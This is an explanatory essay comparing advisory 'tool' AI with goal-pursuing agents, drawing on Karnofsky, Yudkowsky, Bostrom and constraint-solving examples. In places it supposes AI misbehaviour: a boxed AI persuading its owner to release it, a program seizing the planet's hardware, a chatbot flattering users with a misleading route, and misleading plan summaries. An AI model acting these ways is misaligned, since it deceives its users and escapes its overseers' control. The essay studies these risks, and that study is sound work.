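# Constraint-solving AI that tells people how to reach their goals, compared with agents that pursue goals of their own

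## Two ways to use a capable machine: asking it and letting it act

An advisory AI system, or advisor, is designed only to give people information or plans to consider. An AI agent chooses and carries out actions itself, over many steps, to bring about some outcome. The difference matters most for systems more capable than the people who use them, because the consequences of a mistake, or of an aim the makers never intended, may depend heavily on whether the system can act or only answer. Since the 1980s, several writers have proposed versions of an arrangement in which people state a goal and some limits, the machine works out how to reach the goal within those limits, and people carry out the plan.

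Suppose a driver wants to reach the airport by nine o'clock without paying a toll. A map program compares several routes on distance, likely traffic and other factors, and shows the best one. If the route runs past a school at drop-off time, the driver can ask for another. If the program has picked an airport of the same name in another state, the driver can see that the route heads the wrong way and type the destination again. A self-driving car can start from the same request and run much the same calculation, but it then drives the route itself. Over the next forty minutes it has to brake, change lanes and go around a closed road, and it can ask the passenger about almost none of these choices because the answer would come too late.

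A machine may plan in the same way whether it advises a person or acts for them. When it only advises, the person reviews the plan before carrying it out and can catch a mistake before it does any harm, but this takes time and attention. When the machine acts for them, it carries out the plan without that review.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Both machines need some way to tell a good route from a bad one. An objective function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, such as minutes of travel, so that a program can rank the outcomes. An objective function that represents what an agent wants is usually called a utility function. The driver's ban on tolls is a constraint, a condition that a route either meets or fails, and no saving of time makes up for failing it. A constraint solver is a program that takes variables, allowed values and constraints, and either returns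 values that meet every constraint or reports that none exist.

An oracle AI only answers questions, and is usually imagined as much more capable than people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared oracles with three other types of system. A genie carries out one command, then waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended commission to act in the world on broad and perhaps very long-range aims. A tool is software that isn't designed to pursue goals. By these definitions, the self-driving car is a modest sort of genie. A traffic authority's computer would be a small sovereign if it had a standing order to cut congestion and controlled the lights, the tolls and the road-building budget.

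Oracles, genies and sovereigns differ from one another in how much they do before a person next gets a say, whereas a tool differs from all three in how it works internally. An oracle and a tool could therefore have the same interface and give the same answer to the same question. "Advisor" covers both, and leaves open whether the machine has anything that deserves to be called a goal. The boundaries between the types are also blurred. Bostrom pointed out that a genie could show a preview of what it was about to do and wait for approval, which would make it similar to an oracle. Some of the difficulty comes from the terms themselves. *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (Bruiger, 2018) lists "goal" and "agent" among the basic terms of AI that have no clear meaning, and traces much of this vocabulary to a naive borrowing from human experience.

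### Karnofsky's two instruction sets

An entry on the discussion forum LessWrong credits Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, with coining the term "tool AI". He introduced it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build a powerful agent with benevolent aims, or "Friendly AI". The relevant part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), reduces the difference between a tool and an agent to one line of a program.

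A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a body of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also score well. Karnofsky argued that programmers can swap one second step for the other wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, and he thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. For example, Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers aloud, but its operators could have had it print its leading candidate answers with a score beside each.

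Karnofsky's tool takes its data D as given. If more data would help, it can report that, along with why and how to collect them, and a person decides whether to do so. This addresses the worry that a machine told to find the best action would go out and gather information, which is already a way of acting.

Karnofsky's case for safety is that a map program ranks routes by criteria such as travel time and does not score whether the driver accepts the route, so nothing in it favours a display that misleads the driver into accepting. The program may still misread the request and put the wrong route first, but Karnofsky claimed that such errors would not be attempts to mislead. He also warned that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, including a map program's, so finding one that fits does not show that a single quantity drives the program.

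This is why Karnofsky refused to call his tool an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was an agent with its own drive, kept in a box by force. That idea goes back to at least December 1996, when it came up on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. A subscriber proposed letting an AI form any goals it liked, while its hardware prevented it from acting on them until it convinced its owner to trust it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Singularity Institute, objected in *Re: Goal-based AI* (1996) that if any words could persuade a person to open the box, a far more intelligent machine would know them. Karnofsky also knew of a second kind of oracle, with a utility function designed well enough to make it want to answer helpfully, but he judged that about as hard to build as a Friendly agent. A tool in his sense has no drive of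 its own, so it needs neither a box nor good intentions.

The argument depends on the premise that the two steps can be separated. It seemed to Karnofsky intuitively that intelligence consists of considering actions and scoring them before carrying any out, though he added that he was not highly confident. He was also thinking of programs that people write line by line. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, instead adjusts billions of numbers together, and no programmer can point to the place where scoring ends and reporting begins. Yudkowsky's reply, later in 2012, criticized the calculating step itself, which he thought hid most of the difficulty.

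### Where the idea came from

The arrangement has roots in engineering as well as in warnings about AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, described AI systems that would take an engineer's requirements and search for a device to meet them. He distinguished this technical AI from the effort to build machines that deal with human minds.

Eugene Freuder described the same division of labour in a 1997 position paper on constraint programming, the field that builds constraint solvers. The user states a problem and the computer solves it, which he called the Holy Grail of the field. Ten years later, in *Holy Grail Redux*, Freuder (2007) judged the progress disappointing. He had mixed five paper titles from 1995 with five from 2004 and asked people which were which, and it was not easy to tell. Most researchers had kept working on making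 algorithms faster. Freuder wanted better ways to get a complete and correct description of a real problem from the person who has it, and to explain to that person why a solution had or had not been found, with each feeding into the next attempt.

Freuder's favourite application was decision support, in which a machine acts as an advisor and helps people make better choices in business and private life. He valued asking a machine for its convenience, not for safety. In the same essay, he also suggested software "alter egos" to represent people in the electronic world. These would be agents, but he expressed no concern about them.

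In early December 1998, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list about what values, if any, to give a machine more intelligent than people. Bostrom wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) thought this was exactly wrong because nobody could foresee where a fixed set of values would lead. He wanted a machine that sought correct answers instead. At the time, he also wanted to build one quickly, before somebody destroyed the world with nanotechnology.

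Another subscriber, Billy Brown, asked why anyone should build such a thing. Brown (1998) proposed taking Yudkowsky's design and leaving parts out. The program would get one arbitrary top-level goal at a time and stop running once it reached that goal. It would have no module for thinking about its own thought. It could write and modify other programs, but could not rewrite itself while running. Brown wrote that the result would be a very powerful tool, "both less complex and less hazardous" than a sentient, self-improving AI, and that people could have it much sooner.

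Yudkowsky replied within hours, in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality* (1998). He argued that a program has to break hard problems into smaller ones to solve them, so it will form subgoals whatever top-level goal its designers give it. His example was EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program that learned which of its own rules of thumb worked best. Without its ability to watch and improve itself, he said, it "would collapse in a heap". Leaving a feature out does not make a system simpler if the builders must then replace what the feature did. Brown partly conceded in a follow-up on 8 December 1998. He now described a process in which people choose each improvement, tell the AI to write it, and add the code themselves, and he accepted that this could not go on for ever, because sooner or later they would make a sentient version by accident.

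Thirteen years later, Karnofsky had much the same disagreement with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had co-founded Skype and supported the Singularity Institute's work. In a call and a series of emails, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Karnofsky argued that a computer able to work out what the world would look like after various actions could simply report this. Tallinn replied that the process of working it out also had to be safe. A sufficiently powerful program might, for instance, turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check the answer. Karnofsky suggested that prediction might develop as arithmetic had. Once people understood how to make a machine do sums, machines overtook them almost overnight, without rewriting their own code or acquiring anything.

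Tallinn had not considered that scenario, and he wondered how powerful such a predictor could become and whether it would be easier to devise than a program that improves itself. He thought the self-improving program would be easier, since builders could use each version to help develop the next. Karnofsky disagreed and pointed to chess, where people had reached superhuman play by writing the right algorithm themselves and running it on fast machines. DeepMind's AlphaZero weakened that example in 2017 when, given only the rules, it learned chess by playing against itself and beat one of the strongest conventional programs. Karnofsky's other point, that nobody has a perfect simulation of the entire world for a machine to practise in, has held up better. Developers built language models in a way neither man had described, first training them to predict text that people had written and later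 training them further by trial and error.

By 2012, *Thinking Inside the Box*, by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, had examined ways to control an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Karnofsky objected that this paper, too, treated the oracle as an agent in a box. He found the same assumption in a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro on the drives that advanced AI would have, which made acting in the world to accomplish goals part of the definition of AI. An argument that starts from that definition cannot show that a tool would be dangerous, because the definition excludes tools.

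### Easier and safer

Brown's phrase combines an engineering claim, that advisors are easier to build, with a claim about what happens once people use them, that they are safer. The two need separate tests. Karnofsky's readers were already distinguishing them. One commented under the reposted objection that his point was safety, mostly because people get more feedback before anything happens, and that he only seemed to have an intuition that tools were also easier.

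The driving example makes the first claim look stronger than it is. A map program is far easier to build than a self-driving car, but much of what makes the car hard is seeing the road and steering. An agent that works through a keyboard doesn't have to do either. Its actions are text, just as an advisor's answers are, so leaving them out may save little effort. In his reply to Brown, Yudkowsky allowed that a limited machine might be more predictable, but held that it would be less useful to the same degree. For the first claim to mean much, an advisor must be easier to build than an agent that gives the same quality of help.

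"Safer" also needs defining, because there are different kinds of danger. Karnofsky called his own proposed predictor enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. In his emails to Tallinn, he worried more about a person using it to seize control of the world than about the machine getting out of control. An advisor with no aims gives no protection against such a person. Requiring human approval also helps little if the person cannot tell what the approved action will do. One comment on Karnofsky's objection imagines someone asking a tool for peace on earth. The tool tells the user to press Enter, and two years later only crickets are left. Other commenters thought the choice of design would hardly matter, since anyone with a powerful tool could turn it into an agent, and many people would want to. Tallinn had made the same point in 2011 with a short "master"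 program that asks the machine what to do and then does it.

### Three things "a goal of its own" can mean

Much of the argument depends on whether an advisor has goals of its own, and people on opposite sides often mean different things by that.

One kind of goal comes with each question. The driver types "airport", the program searches for routes, and the goal is gone when the driver closes the map. Brown's machine, which stops running when it has finished, has goals only in this sense. So does a constraint solver, and it would be odd to say that the solver wants anything.

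Designers can also write in an aim that stays in place from one question to the next. A self-driving car has a rule against hitting pedestrians whatever address the passenger gives. Advisors can have standing aims too, though sometimes nobody describes them that way. The oracle in Tallinn's example was built to maximise the probability that its answer is true. Early writers focused mostly on aims of this kind. In February 1999, Yudkowsky was still distinguishing goals that programmers impose at startup and have to protect with special code from goals that an AI derives from what it knows.

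The remaining sense, which causes the most alarm, is an aim that nobody supplied and that arises while the system is learning. Brown's message of 9 December 1998 quotes a subscriber who was sure that an AI would want nothing unless somebody gave it a goal or it picked one up by accident "through sloppy programming". Brown answered that Yudkowsky's design was meant to create its own goals from its understanding of the world, and could discard its starting assumptions. Modern systems learn most of their behaviour from data and scores, so an unplanned aim no longer requires a programming mistake. Whether such aims actually appear is disputed. Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) traces the expectation that intelligent systems will pursue goals of their own to the fact that every intelligence people had known came from biological evolution.

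One machine can have goals in all three senses at once. Suppose the driver asks a chatbot for the way to the airport. The driver chose the destination, and the company instructed the chatbot to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests. If training on people's ratings has also taught the chatbot to give the answer that sounds most agreeable, it may describe the route as quicker than it is, which neither the driver nor the company asked for.

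## How a solver turns a stated goal into a plan

A constraint solver is about the simplest useful advisor, and a person can follow every step it takes. In the standard notation, given in Barták's *Constraint Programming*, its input consists of variables x₁ to xₙ, a finite set of possible values for each (its domain), and constraints on which values the variables can take together. The user may want any solution, all of them, or the one that scores best on an objective function.

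Suppose a town must cut its water use by at least 30 percentage points and can spend at most 8 million euros. Its engineers have estimated how much water each of four measures would save, and they assume that the savings can be added together.

| Measure | Cost (million euros) | Saving (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe repair | 4 | 15 |
| Water meters | 3 | 10 |
| Pressure control | 2 | 8 |
| Price rise | 0.5 | 12 |

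Each measure is a variable with two possible values, 1 if the town adopts it and 0 if it doesn't. If r, m, p and t stand for repair, meters, pressure control and the price rise, the constraints are:

15r + 10m + 8p + 12t ≥ 30

4r + 3m + 2p + 0.5t ≤ 8

The objective is to spend as little as possible.

Four yes-or-no choices make 16 combinations. The simplest algorithm, generate-and-test, writes out each combination in full and then checks it. Three of the 16 pass. Repair, meters and the price rise save 37 points for 7.5 million euros. Repair, pressure control and the price rise save 35 points for 6.5 million. The cheapest plan combines meters, pressure control and the price rise, and saves exactly 30 points for 5.5 million.

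### Searching without trying everything

Every extra measure doubles the number of combinations, so a town with forty measures would have more than a trillion. Backtracking avoids trying many of them by setting one variable at a time. When the values chosen so far break a constraint, the program undoes its latest choice and tries another, skipping every combination that begins with the same values. Plain backtracking, though, checks a constraint only once all the variables in it have values. Both of the town's constraints involve all four measures, so plain backtracking would not skip any combinations here.

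Constraint propagation helps much more. After each choice, the program works out what the constraints now imply for the variables it hasn't set yet. The four measures together save 45 points and the town needs 30, so it can give up at most 15. Suppose the solver starts by leaving out pipe repair. That gives up all 15 points, so the town must adopt the other three measures, and the solver has its 5.5 million plan after one guess. It then goes back and tries adopting repair, looking only for a plan that costs less than 5.5 million. Repair takes 4 million of that, which leaves too little for either meters or pressure control. Repair and the price rise together save only 27 points, so the solver has proved that no cheaper plan exists.

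Using the best plan so far to discard others is called branch and bound. Its speed depends partly on finding a good plan early. If the solver had started by adopting repair, it would have found the 7.5 million and 6.5 million plans before the cheapest one. Barták notes that the last improvement usually takes the most computation, and that users can tell the program to stop at any plan that is good enough.

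Propagation seldom removes the need to search. The most common kind, arc consistency, checks two variables at a time and deletes any value that has no compatible partner. For example, suppose three meetings need different times, but only two time slots are available. Any two of the meetings fit, so arc consistency deletes nothing, even though no timetable exists. The program has to try a slot for one meeting before it can detect this. *Constraint Programming* (Van Hentenryck, Saraswat and colleagues, 1996) describes constraint problems in general as NP-hard, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. In practice, a small change to the data can make a fast program very slow.

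A solver can also show that a request is impossible. Suppose the council forbids the price rise. The other three measures together save 33 points, 3 more than the town needs. Each saves more than 3, so the town would have to adopt all of them, at a cost of 9 million euros. Until the budget reaches that amount, the solver will report that no plan fits. Other algorithms start with a complete but faulty plan and repair it bit by bit. Van Hentenryck and colleagues point out that these can be spectacularly successful but generally cannot prove that no solution exists or that a solution is the best one.

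The council can then ask for the plan that comes closest to its goal. With 8 million and no price rise, the most it can save is 25 points, by repairing pipes and installing meters for 7 million. It could accept that, find another million, or allow the price rise. Solvers can relax weaker constraints before stronger ones, but someone has to rank them.

### Why the solver has no stake in the answer

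The user supplies the objective with each question. If the council asks for the largest saving within the budget instead of the lowest cost, the same program returns the 37-point plan, and nothing in it works against the change. The solver also carries nothing over to the next question. Some solvers record dead ends to avoid repeating them, but these records are extra constraints on the current problem and have no bearing on the next town's.

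The solver's model also leaves out the solver and its user. None of its four variables represents the council's vote or the printed plan's effect on its readers. If the council throws the plan away, no score in the program falls. Understating a plan's cost to get it approved wouldn't improve any score either, because approval isn't part of the calculation.

The solver has these properties because its model is narrow, and it would keep them even if it did more than advise. Engineers could connect its output to the town's billing system and pumps, so that a chosen price rise or pressure setting took effect at once. The program would then be more dangerous, because a typing error in the table would affect every household, but it would still have no stake in the result.

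People have also done most of the difficult work before the solver starts. They thought of the four measures, estimated that a price rise would save 12 points, and decided that the savings could be added together. The solver does not account for anything they left out, such as households that cannot afford a higher bill. It also treats the town as unchanging while the plan is carried out. Van Hentenryck and colleagues observed that most constraint programming works "off-line", from a problem stated in advance, whereas a robot's controller has to keep computing as its surroundings change. Planning once for a closed problem is easier than acting continuously, though factories and airlines also have to adapt, to a lesser degree, by repairing their schedules when a machine breaks down or a plane is late.

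Few of the questions people would most like to ask a powerful advisor are closed. For example, "How can the town be sure of enough water in 2060?" doesn't include a list of possible measures or a table of what each would save.

### Karnofsky's program, line by line

In May 2011, Karnofsky wrote out a program, only a few lines long, for answering questions of this kind. He called it a "Google Maps AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The program appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn.

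The solver first builds a utility function from what the user typed. For the town, this means turning a sentence about water in 2060 into a rule that scores possible futures. Karnofsky assumed that the program would be as good as a person at understanding what a speaker wants.

The next line starts a loop over every possible action. For each one, `prediction_function` takes the action and a fixed body of data, larger than any person could process, and returns the outcome that would follow. The utility function scores that outcome. If the score is the highest so far, the program stores the action.

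When the list of actions runs out, the last line calls `report` on the leading action. Karnofsky wanted `report` to have an interface like a map program's, which would break the action into parts and show what would probably happen at different times and under different assumptions. The user could then add constraints or change the goal and run the program again.

Karnofsky's program uses a generate-and-test loop with an objective function, the same method that checks all 16 of the town's combinations. Predicting an outcome in the water problem means adding up at most four numbers, but his program has to forecast what the world would be like after any action anyone might take. Karnofsky thought prediction was the only component that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he expected developers to build it by copying the human method onto better hardware.

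Tallinn replied that `prediction_function` was what worried him. Because they had defined the program as able to match people at every intellectual task, he later called the function "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. He also worried about side effects, and suggested testing any apparently safe design by asking what the machine would do with an extremely hard question, such as whether a certain program will ever halt, and what would keep its efforts harmless.

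Karnofsky answered that anyone who compares several courses of action must be able to estimate their consequences without carrying them out. People do this all the time, and he saw no reason why a formula that turns an action and some data into a prediction should interfere with the world. He seems right about what prediction requires, and the water solver is a small example. But his argument leaves open how to build a predictor for the open world, and how much else such a predictor would have to contain.

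Another of Tallinn's worries applies less to solvers. He thought that a powerful optimiser would be safe only if it and each of its parts stopped at "enough", and that a program that maximises is easier to write than one that stops. In branch and bound, the programmer only has to add one number that defines "enough", and stopping there usually saves computing time. His worry applies more to a system whose parts nobody wrote by hand, because there may be no obvious place to put that number.

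### Yudkowsky's four unexplained parts

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky identified four components of the program whose workings Karnofsky had not described, and called them "magical" for that reason. One component identifies what the user wants, and a world model predicts what would follow from an action. A planner finds a good action without examining every possible action, and an explainer describes it to the user.

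Karnofsky's code has no planner and simply tries everything. Even for roads, real map programs search more selectively. Yudkowsky gave the example of A* search, which adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left and explores the routes with the lowest total first. A faster version, weighted A*, guarantees only a route whose length is within a known factor of the shortest.

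He used the Rubik's Cube to show that good prediction doesn't remove the problem. Anyone can work out exactly what a given series of turns will do to a cube, but that doesn't reveal which series will solve it. By his account, it took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. The search would be far harder for Karnofsky's loop, because "all possible actions" includes every letter the town could send and every machine it could build. A planner can examine only a tiny share of these, so its answer will depend on which plans it generates most easily, as well as on the score it gives them. If it never generates a plan to store winter rain underground, the town won't hear about it, however well that plan would have scored.

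The Rubik's Cube also counts against the idea of copying human prediction onto faster hardware. Nobody solves a cube in 20 moves by unaided planning. People found such solutions by studying the puzzle's structure and writing a program that works differently from a brain. Yudkowsky concluded that an advisor able to beat humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code, which makes the planner look more like a research institute than a map program.

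He had also argued earlier that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, because good answers are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes this argument and calls it vague, arguing that ordinary software finds good answers without such goals. Constraint solvers partly support Karnofsky. They must repeatedly choose what to examine next, and a fixed rule, such as taking the most constrained variable first, often works very well. No such rule is known for choosing which experiment or line of mathematics to pursue, so the dispute remains unresolved for research questions.

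The explainer is harder to build than it looks. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions, so somebody has to choose what to leave out. In a later exchange with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky imagined an AI comparing two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. Every plan has countless effects, and the AI may not mention the loss of the music unless it has some measure of how much the music matters. Building an explainer therefore requires much of the same understanding of human wishes as writing the utility function.

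Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, wrote that the ability to summarise a plan is "nearly the entirety of the problem". The best plan for a large goal would probably be a long series of emails, payments and typed commands rather than a recognisable proposal, so people could judge it only from the summary, which might mislead them. Armstrong did see some use in a list of terrible plans, because it would show the designers where the machine had misunderstood them and let them correct it.

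Karnofsky was more hopeful about explanations. He thought programmers had repeatedly built understandable displays, such as the route on a map, for programs whose raw calculations nobody could read. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The program blended 107 algorithms, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good interfaces for this, but neither man offered evidence about them.

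Yudkowsky concluded from the four parts that an advisor and an agent would be much more alike inside than outside, since both need to model the world and identify what their users want. He said he would hire mostly the same team to build either. He compared doubting this to supposing that an expert in predicting orange sales couldn't predict banana sales. He granted that the team could skip the problems of self-modification if people could build an advisor that never modified itself, but he thought this was unlikely to be possible and that self-modification was only one dimension of the work.

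### How far the parts have come

In 2012, both men were arguing about components that nobody had yet. Large language models now provide versions of them, and researchers have tested at least two: turning a request into a formal problem, and planning.

In *CP-Agent*, Stefan Szeider (2025) tested the translation step with a program built around Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. In each of three runs, the program turned all 101 problems in a standard collection from plain English into correct constraint models. Earlier methods, which followed a fixed series of steps with an older model, had reached about 70 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Szeider had first clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements and corrected 19 of the reference models used for marking. One statement asked for a "magic square" when the problem called for a "magic sequence". The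 perfect score therefore shows that the language model can formalise a request once a person has made it clear.

Wording strongly affected earlier models. In *When Words Change the Model*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) reworded ten textbook problems and a Sudoku without changing the underlying mathematics, then gave GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 one attempt at each. When a problem about scheduling car production became one about knapsacks, all three models replaced the separate order for each type with a single total. With a distracting phrase added, such as a request to "maximise" something that needed no maximising, the best model set up the right problem in only 5 of 11 cases. Newer systems can also ask the user questions before modelling. *ORPilot* (2026) and *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) propose this for requests that leave out an objective or a constraint.

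Progress in planning has been faster. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 newly generated tasks of the kind used in planning competitions, such as delivering packages by truck or rearranging hundreds of blocks. A separate program checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-3.5, released a few years earlier, solved none. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with a random string, Gemini still solved 231.

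The conventional planners still have some advantages. They often finish within seconds on a single processor, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips. A language model is also not guaranteed to produce a valid plan, or to find a plan when one exists. Corrêa and colleagues judge conventional planners decisively better at finding the shortest plan. A town that wanted proof that its request was impossible should still use a solver.

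Each task also came with a file that listed the available actions and exactly what each one does, so the models had to plan but did not have to build a world model. Success in these tests is therefore good evidence about Yudkowsky's planner in a closed world. It is much weaker evidence about the town's question, where the harder part may be predicting what people will do about water over several decades.

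### Does separating the steps make an advisor easier?

Karnofsky's argument depended on separating calculation from execution. He challenged his critics to name a way to build AGI in which people could deliberately design its utility function but could not replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to communicate. Yudkowsky answered his appeal to existing software with examples of programs that act without user approval. A computer moves data around its memory without showing a pop-up, a car's stability control brakes a wheel on its own, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds.

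In those examples, working out what to do can still be separated from doing it. An engineer could make the stability control display its advice instead of acting on it, but the driver would read it too late to stay on the road. The examples do weaken Karnofsky's inference from past software that advisors are the natural default, since people leave themselves out of a decision whenever asking them would take too much time or effort.

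Developers can easily separate a language model's output from its execution, because the model produces text and they decide whether to show it to a person or pass it to a program that carries it out. Training blurs a second separation, between scoring options and reporting them. Karnofsky's case for safety depends on this second separation, since he wanted a report that faithfully displays the calculation. His case for leaving out execution depends only on the first.

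The outer separation does little to support the claim that advisors are easier to build. If execution is a single replaceable line, removing it saves only that line. Asked whether Tallinn's "master" loop would be a trivial addition, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". His argument about separation and Yudkowsky's about shared difficulty support each other here, since nearly all the work goes into the calculation, and most of that work is the same for an advisor and an agent. The advisor may even take more work, because an agent can carry out a plan that it couldn't explain, although a careful developer would want the explanation in both cases.

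Szeider needed to add little to an ordinary language model to make it an agent, though one confined to writing and testing programs. He put the model in a generic loop where it could run code, get the result and try again, and he added fewer than 50 lines of guidance on constraint problems. Most of the ability came from the model itself, which can also be used to answer questions in a chat window.

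AI systems gave broadly useful answers before they could act dependably over many steps, which gives some support to the claim that advisors are easier to build than agents. One likely reason for this order is that a person who reads the advice at each step can catch some of the errors. If nobody corrects them, a 20-step task succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time, even when each step goes right 95 per cent of the time. In a 2023 discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one commenter was surprised that AI had become so general while remaining "extremely non-agentic", and thought that both camps had been fairly wrong. Another replied that development was heading towards agents by default.

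## Stating the goal and its limits completely enough

The water solver found its cheapest plan, at 5.5 million euros, in a table of four measures. Suppose an engineer adds a fifth measure, closing the main valve to one outlying district, which saves 30 points and costs 0.1 million. This meets the target on its own and fits within the budget, so the solver now recommends cutting off the district and doing nothing else. The solver has worked correctly, because the council asked for the cheapest plan that saves at least 30 points and no constraint required that every household keep its water.

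The new row also changes the rest of the ranking. The five measures make 32 combinations. Of these, 17 meet both constraints, but 14 of those cut off the district. The council's earlier plan drops to tenth, behind nine cheaper plans that all leave the district dry.

The limit was missing before the fifth row appeared, but this made no difference because the engineers had listed only measures they would be willing to carry out. An open-ended search doesn't have this protection. Karnofsky wanted his program to score every possible action, which would include closing the valve. Searching for the lowest cost makes matters worse, because a harmful shortcut often costs the person asking little but causes large losses for others. The table, for example, doesn't include the residents' losses.

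### Servants, genies and fixed objectives

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described this danger in 1984, in a passage quoted in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012). He wrote that when people let servants choose how to reach a goal, the wider the servants' range of methods, "the more we expose ourselves to accidents and incidents". People may not realise that the servants have misread their goals until it is too late to turn back.

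Minsky also thought that human goals are themselves ambiguous, not just hard to express. If he was right, more careful drafting cannot produce a complete statement of the goal, because people settle some of their preferences only when they face a particular choice. The council may have no view on how low water pressure can fall in the evening until it sees a plan that lowers it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates this with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a described outcome happens. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The user could add that she must be alive, but that would still allow a rescue that leaves her in a coma. The device has a regret button and avoids futures in which the user presses it,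 but in the story a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. Yudkowsky concluded that no short wish is safe, because ruling out every bad route would require stating all of a person's values.

The Outcome Pump never shows its plan, whereas an advisor given the same wish would have had to propose blowing up the gas main and wait for someone to act on it. The story is therefore good evidence that short goals leave out a great deal, but weaker evidence about what happens when somebody reads the plan first.

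Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, applies the argument to the whole field in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people define an objective and the machine does the rest. He thinks people have very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly outside a laboratory or a game. For example, a program that recommends medical treatment should take account of what patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers want, and its designers cannot specify all of this in advance. Russell proposes that machines should remain uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it.

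Suppose the water program assigns a 1 per cent chance to the council finding the cut-off unacceptable, and counts that outcome as a loss of 500 million euros. If it has to decide without more information, the expected cost of the cut-off is 0.1 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.1 million. The alternative costs 5.5 million, so the program recommends closing the valve. If it can ask the council first, the expected cost is only 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 5.5, or about 0.15 million. Russell's point is that a program can average its uncertainty into a single objective only if it can't receive any more evidence about that objective.

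This helps only if the program already treats the objection as possible. If it assigns zero probability to people minding the loss of their water, it has no reason to ask them. Russell notes that the mathematical guarantees for such machines depend on assumptions about their initial beliefs. His approach requires designers to avoid ruling out any limit, which is somewhat easier than listing them all.

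### Writing harm into the plan's constraints

Ten years after Minsky's warning, the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni tried to define harm avoidance in a way that a planning program could check. They named their paper *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They were thinking of software agents, such as one told to free disk space that might delete files its owner needs.

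Weld and Etzioni distinguished two types of condition. The planner must never violate a "dont-disturb" condition, so it has to drop or change any action that would make the condition false. It may violate a "restore" condition, as long as it makes the condition true again before it finishes. In the town, "no household drinks contaminated water" is a "dont-disturb" condition. "The road surface is intact" is a "restore" condition, because workers must dig up a road to repair the pipe beneath it and can resurface it afterwards.

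Someone still has to put each condition in the right group. If the council makes an uninterrupted water supply a dont-disturb condition, it rules out ordinary pipe repairs, which stop the water for an afternoon. If the council makes it a restore condition, the planner can cut off the district until the inspector has measured the town's water use, then reconnect it.

The method also depends on the planner's description of each action. A rule about household supply blocks the valve closure only if the planner's data state that closing the valve leaves those homes without water. The town's table lists only costs and savings, so the rule would not block the closure. Indirect effects are even harder to handle. A price rise doesn't turn off anyone's tap, but a poor family may wash less because of it, and a yes-or-no condition cannot express how much of that is too much. Weld and Etzioni showed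 how a planner could respect a list of harms, but they left people to write the list. They presented their work as a call for others to take up the broader questions of how to define harm and when an agent should stop people from harming themselves.

### Adding a limit after seeing the plan

An advisor's users can build up that list as they go. *Explaining Ourselves* (Freuder, 2017) describes a simple "matchmaker" program, which Freuder had studied with Richard Wallace, that imitates a conversation with a salesperson. The program suggests a solution, and the user answers "no, because" and gives a reason. The program adds the reason as a constraint and suggests another solution, and this repeats until the user is satisfied.

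The council's reason for rejecting a plan matters as much as the rejection. If the council only rejects the valve closure, the solver moves to the next plan in its ranking, which closes the valve and also raises the price, for 0.6 million. The council would have to reject nine plans in a row to get back to its original one. If the council adds "because everyone must keep their water", that one constraint removes all 14 plans that cut off the district.

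A reason stated as a broad rule can also exclude options that nobody has thought of yet. "Every home must receive at least 100 litres per person per day" would exclude both the valve closure and a plan that turned off the whole town's water at night and left homes with less than that. But the solver needs more information about the effects of each measure to apply a broader rule.

This process gives an advisor an advantage over an agent with the same incomplete instructions. The council's first mistake wastes a few minutes of reading, whereas an agent connected to the valves would already have cut off the district. The process also makes an advisor somewhat easier to build, because its instructions only need to be complete enough to produce plans that a person can assess and correct, while an agent's have to be good enough for the plan it carries out. An agent that waits for approval before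 each major step gets part of the same benefit but works more slowly.

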